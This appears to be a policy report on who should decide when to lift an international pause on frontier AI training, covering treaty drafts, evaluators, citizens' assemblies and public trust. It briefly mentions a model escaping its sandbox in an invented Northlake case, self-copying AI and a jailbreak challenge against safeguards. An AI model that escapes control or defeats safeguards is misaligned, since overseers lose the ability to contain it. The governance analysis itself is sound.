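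METR has wanted a more formal role for some time. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and called for outside evaluators with guaranteed access to assess new models before developers scale them up. That is the right time to decide about training, but METR asked only to evaluate the models and did not ask for a veto over them.

Its founder, Beth Barnes, has also warned that lawmakers and executives were relying on safety tests that did not yet exist, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. An evaluator with this concern has good reason not to certify any model, because the developer could point to the certificate if the model later caused a disaster.

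Evaluators can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that the organisation declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released the model that month anyway. If Anthropic had needed Apollo's approval, this refusal would have blocked the release, and Apollo would have had to say what further evidence it needed.

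## Proposals for an international decision-maker

A national regulator can enforce a pause only within its own borders, so a pause that binds both American and Chinese developers needs a treaty or something close to one. Drafts of such treaties describe the limits on training in great detail but contain much less about lifting them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how such an agreement should end.

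### Raising a limit and ending a treaty

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A relaxation condition must hold before the cap can rise, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement for good. Finke expects the cap to rise in steps. Because a high enough cap no longer restricts anyone, the parties would in practice end the pause through a series of relaxations.

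He looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly explain how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, any party could end the whole agreement on two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan did so. Several arms treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea used one to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties do not accept that it has left.

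The gap is understandable, because nobody who signed those treaties expected nuclear or biological weapons to become safe. A pause on AI training is meant to end, so its drafters have few precedents to follow.

### Four tests for a condition

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests, listed here in the order of importance he suggests:

- **Accuracy.** Does meeting the condition show that the risk has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper?
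- **Sovereignty.** Does a country keep a way out if its view of the risks and benefits changes?
- **Verifiability.** Can every party tell without dispute that the condition holds?
- **Precedent.** Have similar conditions worked in earlier treaties?

The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would give accuracy less weight. The table shows Finke's ratings.

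| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
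| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Under international law, the parties to a treaty with no exit condition can still end it by unanimous consent. A time limit is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to train, and lobbyists would know when to press governments. If the pause were set to end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident. If it were set to end once a global AI project existed, any country whose membership was essential could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

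Finke's ratings are rough, since his table gives the treaty with no exit condition a medium score on precedent while his discussion calls it low. The ratings also cannot simply be added up. If the tests are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the order above, and high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 and an incident-free period second with 21. But Finke doubts that an incident-free period under tight limits would show that training without them was safe.

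He uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and lost jobs. It is the most accurate condition and the hardest to define. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the first result had counted as proof of good safeguards under a treaty, the treaty's limits would have been relaxed too early.

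### Five years to agree on conditions

Because nobody can yet say how much preparedness is enough, Finke recommends imposing the limits first and writing the conditions later. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before they had agreed what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. AI develops too quickly for countries to wait, so Finke wants the restrictions to apply during the research.

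The agreement would last five years. In that time the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the pause and to judge whether the world had met them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

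The organisation would therefore judge the evidence, while governments would set the criteria and so accept the remaining risk. Finke leaves the criteria to governments because some will fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that were too strict or too lax for them. A government that expected to be overruled might never sign, or might sign and then break the agreement, since Finke assumes that it would lose little except its reputation. This argument rests on what governments will tolerate, so it would hold even if the experts had better judgement than governments.

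Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The agreement has a five-year term, so it would presumably lapse. If so, any government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal and wait for the term to end.

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke wants the signatories to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. But the notice period also determines how soon a signatory could resume training. The statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A country that had kept its chips could therefore have a new model eight to ten months after giving notice.

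### A treaty run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would make a pause much harder to end. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many recent models already exceed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

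An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Under it, a technical body of specialists would monitor training and could pause a run that showed worrying abilities or behaviour until they judged it safe to continue. The body could also propose a higher limit for everyone. Either country could veto that proposal or a decision to end a pause on a run. Other countries could only recommend amendments.

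The general ban would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting it, including a record of several years of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open, and the draft treaty does not bind the council to any of these conditions.

The draft is weaker on reimposing limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore let the change lapse by withholding consent.

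A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These terms deliberately make withdrawal a poor way to restart training, but they also make the treaty much harder to sign for a government that wants to keep a way out.

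### Designs that leave the decision open

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a pause implemented through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years and that the paper covers only the case where both the United States and China want it.

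Holliday, Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen defend the idea in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether to pause and do not say who would decide to resume. A restart would at least be slow, because factories would first have to produce training chips again. That would be difficult to hide, so other countries would have some warning. But a pause that had gone on too long would also be slow to end.

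They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work. Someone would have to approve that work from the start, so the plan needs a decision-maker long before the ten years are over.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve large training runs and the release of models. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee that the systems were safe, and PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. In its proposal, the group does not explain who would run the agency or whether governments could overrule it. PauseAI also wants every member of the United Nations to sign its proposed treaty, which would give each of 193 governments a chance to delay the start.

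The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The statement does not name anyone to decide when either condition has been met. A government that wanted to resume could cite a favourable survey of scientists while its rival cited a different one.

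### A limit that loosens by itself

A fixed cap on computing power can also stop working without anyone deciding to end the pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as training methods improve. Over Finke's five years, the total improvement would be

3⁵ = 243

A training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations would then produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. To keep models from becoming more capable, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring training. Over the ten years of a hardware pause, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of about 59,000, so a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need two.

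Progress would probably slow if nobody could try new methods on large models. Even so, the estimate explains why Scher and colleagues also want to ban some AI research, and why Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that the length of their pause depends on gains in training efficiency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the cap, and that regulators have the power to change it quickly. The panel could compare how much computing power successive models need to reach the same scores on a broad set of tests. This would keep the cap meaningful, but it would not show whether the world still needs one.

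Finke raises the possibility of restricting dangerous abilities directly, for example by banning any AI that can copy itself without help. Such a ban might never need relaxing. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### What nuclear inspectors leave to governments

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a moratorium, notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had backed the idea of an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA separates technical findings from political decisions. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and check it against what each country has declared. They report to the director general, who passes evidence of a breach to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board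 decides whether the country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The two stages can be far apart. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations. The board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Britain, France and Germany spent much of the time in between negotiating with Tehran. Governments put off the political decision, but they could not easily deny the inspectors' findings, which were already on record. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring inspectors to report before governments vote.

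National regulators such as Japan's, not the IAEA, license reactors and decide when they may restart, so PauseAI's agency would have a power that the IAEA lacks. Scher and colleagues also say that their council emulates the IAEA's board, but no single country can veto the board's decisions.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors examine the jobs using the most computing power, check whether those jobs are for research on new capabilities, and limit how long AI agents work on their own. Inspectors could count chips and hours much as nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium. But those counts, like an auditor's checks on a developer, would only show whether a country was keeping its promise.

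### When one government can block the rest

Suppose safety research has gone well and each government is 95% likely to approve a restart, independently of the others. With two governments, the chance that both approve is 0.95², or about 90%. Finke's 32 NATO members and China make 33 governments, and the chance that all approve is 0.95³³, or about 18%. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure would probably be higher, but unanimity becomes a serious obstacle as the group grows.

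Scher and colleagues reasonably consider the veto a protection against short-term pressure to weaken the treaty, since a certifier whom impatient governments can outvote offers little safety. But a government might also block a restart for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI, and China might want to preserve that result, so the pause could continue after the danger has passed.

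Under Finke's plan, a refusal would probably end the pause rather than prolong it, because the agreement expires unless the parties extend it, so a cautious minority could not keep the pause going. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions if unanimity looks unrealistic. Requiring a large majority that includes both the United States and China would leave only those two countries with vetoes, though theirs are the most dangerous. The treaty could at least require a government that blocks a restart to explain what evidence would change its mind, much as the FDA must give a drug company written reasons for putting its trial on hold.

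### A rival that has not signed

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to restrain others, the next rival might take a couple of years to catch up, less than half the five years of Finke's agreement. A certifier who needed all five years might not get them, because governments would be weighing the remaining risk of their own models against the risk of a rival's.

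ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more encouraging about what a rival could do. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from leaks, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down.

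This is a good reason not to end a short pause in panic. It is less reassuring for a long pause, because a country that had caught up could start its own exploratory work, and five years would give it plenty of time. Keeping advanced chips from countries outside the agreement is better protection. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

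### Experts who disagree and governments that disagree with them

Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The experts would disagree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest put it lower.

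The way a council combines its members' estimates could decide the result. Suppose five experts put the risk of resuming at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and the treaty allows at most 2%. Training would resume if the council used the median, which is 1%, but not if it used the average, which is 12.3%. The parties would need to choose the method before they saw the estimates, for the same reason that a developer should set its criteria before testing a model.

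Finke also considers giving the council narrower questions, similar to mathematicians' lists of unsolved problems. Experts might agree that somebody had solved a particular problem even if they disagreed about the overall danger. That would make the council's job easier, but governments would still have to decide whether those were the right problems.

Governments may also reject the council's tolerance for risk. One might worry more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, and another might accept a risk that the experts thought reckless. Finke treats these differences as a reason to let governments set the conditions for ending the pause. But no government can accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries, who would face the same danger.

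One compromise would be to require approval from both the experts and the governments. Governments could still block a restart, but a political bargain could not override the experts' assessment of the evidence. Requiring both approvals would also make a permanent pause more likely, so it would suit a fixed-term treaty better than one of unlimited duration.

### Talks between the United States and China

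Nautilus reported in autumn 2026 that the U.S. and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In September, however, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the employees' claims and recommended that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

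That is still a long way from a shared certifier. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path, with secure communication between officials in the second stage and negotiations over limits on training in the third. The council and technical body would start work only in the fourth.

Finke suggests a much smaller step, a survey of AI experts in both countries about the main risks and the most promising ways to reduce them. He expects contradictory answers at first, but thinks the survey could reveal unnoticed agreement. He also wants AI companies to develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into sufficient conditions for relaxing a treaty. Negotiators would then have something specific to argue about before choosing who decides.

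## Advisory input and public consent

Technical experts can estimate the chance that a resumed training run will end in disaster, but knowing the odds does not entitle them to accept the risk for everyone else. Before a drug trial, each patient reads about the dangers and signs a consent form. Someone has to consent to a training run on the public's behalf, because an AI developer cannot collect signatures from everyone a frontier model might harm, and if it tried, a single refusal would keep the run stopped.

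People sensibly leave many dangerous decisions to experts. Airline passengers let the pilot decide whether to fly around a storm, but they chose to board, and everyone on board wants to land safely at the same airport. People want different things from AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% worried that it would take jobs. A specialist in model behaviour has no special skill at weighing cures against jobs, or at deciding what chance of catastrophe the cures would justify.

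### Having a say, fair procedure and good results

A certifier's decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they would have decided differently. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in 1970 and developed the distinction in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from citizens having a say, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from a government solving their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials are open, hear the people affected and answer for what they do as they turn public input into policy.

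These sources can conflict. Voters could approve a restart by 70% in a referendum, and the result could still be terrible if the model then escaped. A secret committee of engineers might be right every time, but nobody outside could question it. A certifier that heard every objector might be fair, yet finish after a less careful foreign developer had built the same model. Elected officials and the public can also disagree, as in Niigata, where the governor approved a reactor restart that most residents thought premature.

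A new certifier has no record of good results to point to, and a rare failure may take years to appear, so it has to rely on public input and fair procedure. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) offers some evidence that fairness helps. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that fair treatment affected their view of the authorities more than winning or losing did. People may care more about the outcome, though, when they fear a catastrophe rather than a fine.

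### Experts

Governments usually appoint expert advisers for their qualifications. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and nearly 100 experts contributed. They summarised the evidence and recommended no policies. They recorded that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, others considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

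That is useful advice, because it tells a certifier where the science runs out, but it does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

Experts in a small field often share teachers, employers and assumptions, so they can all miss the same danger. A certifier can reduce this problem by publishing the experts' business ties and reserving panel seats for people from other fields, such as aviation safety. Another problem is that officials can ask experts one question and base their decision on a different one, as the FDA did when it approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug after ten of its 11 advisers had voted against it.

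### Representatives of interests

A council of interests gets its members from organisations such as unions, consumer groups, developers, banks, hospitals and foreign governments. These members know things that AI researchers don't. For example, hospital staff can say how long their hospital would take to recover from a cyberattack, and a developer's staff know which alarms their colleagues ignore.

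In March 2026 the Edinburgh Futures Institute hosted a stakeholder assembly called the Data and AI Exchange. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the Exchange's main recommendations to the British government included a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. This would let the government also hear from people who don't represent an organisation.

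Such councils tend to hear from whoever is already organised. In Radio New Zealand's *Citizens assemblies* (2026), the essayist Mika Hervel complains that parliamentary committees, which take evidence from anyone who volunteers it, hear from the "usual suspects again and again". With AI, the people who come forward are less likely to be the best informed or the most affected, which is the usual defence of relying on volunteers. A clerk who will lose her job in two years may not know it yet, and she may have no union to speak for her. Delegates also find it hard to change their minds because they answer to their members.

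Rival developers could give evidence on a competitor's restart but should have no vote, as on an industry-funded standards body. Foreign governments would probably have to accept the same terms. Americans' support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when the question included the condition that the United States give up control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

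### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly works somewhat like a jury. Organisers draw people at random, adjust the draw so the group resembles the population, and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations.

One of the best-documented assemblies on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre, part of a university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 (about 2.5% of the 7,000) said they were willing and able to attend. The organisers then drew 40 participants from the volunteers, weighting the draw so that the group would match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

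The draw partly corrected for the low share of volunteers on the political right, who made up 11.2% of survey respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly. It overcorrected for education. People with a university-level degree made up 44% of respondents, 49.2% of volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly.

Over two weekends, participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and voted on proposals. They adopted 20, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit companies' ethics, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. These are sensible positions on AI in general, but they are weak evidence of how citizens would judge one developer's application to restart training. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a much narrower question.

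Whoever organises an assembly can influence what it concludes. The EPFL AI Center helped pay for this one, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. Participants viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start, and they asked for long-term funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. This could have happened without anyone acting improperly. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge only the speakers they had heard. An assembly advising on a restart should therefore let critics of the developer choose some of the speakers.

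Max Rashbrooke suggests that 100 representative people would probably reach much the same conclusions as the whole country. But on a close question, a panel could disagree with the country by chance. If 55% of the country would approve a restart after deliberation, a randomly chosen panel of 101 would still vote against it about 16% of the time. That risk is acceptable if the panel only advises, but it is a reason for caution about letting the panel make the final decision.

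In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), a blogger writing as Xiyue argues that citizens’ assemblies are well suited to setting the acceptable level of risk beforehand and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Assemblies could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Xiyue would not ask them to diagnose a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. For a pause, citizens could help write the resumption criteria and later examine the certifier’s record, while others judged the evidence in between.

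AI might let many more people take part. Rose (2026) proposes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* using it to collect and combine public views on a scale that was previously impossible. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such methods. A certifier should at least avoid using an applicant's own model to summarise the objections to it.

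### Whom the public trusts

Pollsters have asked about trust in several ways. Anthropic's survey ran in November and December 2025. Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, published its latest results in *AI Governance*. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports how 1,690 American adults answered in June 2026, while the government's order against Anthropic's models was in force. The Swiss figures come from 734 respondents to the EPFL AI Center's survey.

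| Survey | Question | Experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Fathom | Whom people trust to govern AI | 71% | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| Verasight | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety | Not offered | 49% | 16% |
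| EPFL AI Center | "Who should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts?" | 17% (independent oversight bodies) | 31% (Swiss) | 6% |

Experts ranked first in both American surveys that listed them as an option. The Swiss answers suggest that people can trust someone's judgement without wanting that person in charge. Swiss respondents trusted universities most to develop and use AI responsibly (57%), but more of them gave the main responsibility for governing AI to the government than to independent bodies.

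The surveys disagree on whether Americans trust companies or the government more. Fathom has put companies ahead in every wave. In 2025 it asked whom people trusted to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" (Axios, *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds*, 2025). People may trust a company to build guardrails but not to decide how society uses AI, which would explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. In February 2026, Pew found slightly more distrust of the government, with 67% having little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively and 59% saying the same of companies developing AI responsibly (The Next Web, 2026).

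Many people have no settled view. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they did not know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic. Among the Swiss respondents, 27% did not know who should be responsible. "Independent experts" is also a flattering label, and it may mean a professor to one person and a former OpenAI engineer to another.

None of these questions covered who should end a pause. A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll came closer. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% of Americans wanted development of powerful AI to stop until someone could assess its safety, and 47% wanted it to slow down. The 30% did not say whose assessment they would accept.

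### Giving advice some weight

Advisers can influence a decision without making it. The easiest way to increase their influence is to publish their advice before the decision. The certifier may still ignore the advice, but everyone will know that it did. The advice should include minority views so that a divided panel does not look united.

Some arrangements go further and require decision-makers to respond to the advice they receive. Since 1988, the US energy secretary has had to respond in writing when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board recommends a safety measure, normally within 45 days. If the secretary rejects a recommendation and the board repeats it, the secretary must publish a final decision with reasons. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community must also explain why it rejects a recommendation from its citizens' assemblies.

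The law can also make advice harder to override. In New York State, a town board needs a majority plus one of all its members to approve certain building projects against the county planning agency's advice. On a board of five, that means four votes instead of three. A certifier could likewise need an extra vote to end a pause, but only when its experts oppose a restart. This only works if the certifier has several members, so it would not have constrained a commerce secretary acting alone.

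Finally, a court can check the certifier's reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials had not adequately explained why they were dropping it. A judge could similarly send back a decision to end a pause, without having to decide whether the model was safe, if the certifier had ignored its advisers' main objection.

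### An invented application

In this invented example, a developer called Northlake stopped a training run in February after the model got out of its sandbox. The certifier in Northlake's country is a five-member commission. A year earlier, 100 citizens chosen by lot had recommended that no more than 1 in 10,000 escape attempts should succeed. The legislature adopted that figure, and the commission can depart from it only if it publishes its reasons. If the commission misses a deadline, the run stays paused.

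| Date | What happens | Who gains access to the secret annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Northlake applies with a safety case, a log of every test and a secret annex on gaps in its monitoring | The commissioners and their staff |
| 5 March | The commission publishes the application without the annex, and explains why it withheld it | A lawyer with security clearance, who argues for the public |
| 31 March | Evaluators chosen by the commission report 12,000 escape attempts, none of them successful | The evaluators, from the start of their work |
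| 10 April | Nine experts and a council of interests publish their advice | Three experts with security clearance |
| 30 April | The commission votes and answers both bodies in writing | Nobody new |
| 15 May | Work can restart, unless a court has stopped it | The judge, if someone sues |

By the rule of three, 12,000 attempts without a success show only that the success rate is probably below 1 in 4,000. Seven of the nine experts therefore oppose a full restart until the evaluators have made another 18,000 attempts. They would accept a 45-day run on computers with no outside connection. The three who have read the annex tell the others that they found no reason in it for a more favourable view, but do not describe the gaps.

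The lawyer argues that publishing one page of the annex would embarrass Northlake without helping an attacker, and the commission publishes the page. British courts use similar lawyers, called special advocates, in some national security cases. They usually cannot discuss the case with the people they represent after reading the secret evidence, so they are only a partial substitute for an open hearing.

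Banks on the council ask for three weeks' notice before any full restart so they can strengthen their defences. A rival developer wants a longer pause, and the commission notes the developer's commercial interest. A foreign government asks for the annex but receives only the public test results.

On 30 April, three of the five commissioners vote for a full restart because a developer abroad is catching up. The motion fails because overriding the experts takes four votes. All five then approve the disconnected run and promise to give the banks their notice. A fourth vote would have allowed the full restart, but the commission would then have had to explain in public why it accepted evidence for 1 in 4,000 when the citizens had asked for 1 in 10,000.

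Before 15 May, a resident who objected in writing can ask a court to check whether the commission answered her. If she does not sue, or loses, the disconnected run begins. Northlake can apply for a full restart once the evaluators have made the remaining 18,000 attempts.

### Company control, unchecked regulators and empty consultation

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk society accepts. She asks who selects embedded evaluators, and thinks a body like the one Hassabis proposes would give developers too much influence over its funding and operation. She thinks a pause called by a government would avoid the suspicion of self-interest and give the government time to build an independent regulator with its own experts.

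Ramos is right that companies have no authority to accept the risk for everyone else. Her objection is weaker when companies only supply evidence that nobody else has. Hassabis also wants independent experts to hold most of the seats on his board. Ramos's alternative, in turn, depends on governments that many people distrust. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party would handle it better than the other.

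Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, distrusts the regulators instead. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), he complained that Amodei's November essay discussed aligning AI at length but ignored the problem of aligning the officials who control its kill switch. Amodei had proposed legal protections against favouritism in June, but the worry is reasonable because the Commerce Department used such a switch that month without outside review.

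Published advice, higher voting thresholds and court review would all limit such an official, and a citizens' panel could examine the certifier's decisions every few years. There is no final answer to who checks the panel, but misleading experts, judges and randomly chosen citizens is much harder than misusing a power that nobody else reviews.

Consultation can also become a way to delay. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 citizens that took from September to December to consider AI in health care. If a certifier convened such a jury only after a developer had applied, the pause would last months longer, and opponents of a restart could keep asking for more hearings. Northlake's case took 60 days because the citizens had finished their work the year before and the two advisory bodies worked at the same time.

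Public consultation can also be just for show. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals on climate change, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected three of them immediately, and his government weakened others. The citizens later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In November 2026, a panel of about 150 Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy and technology. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said only that they would inform its work, which does not commit it to acting on any of them.

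A duty to respond to advice makes it harder for a certifier to ignore, but one that had already made up its mind could still reply without reconsidering. The law could require the certifier to report each year how often advice had changed its decisions, though a low number might mean either that it ignored advice or that its first drafts were good.
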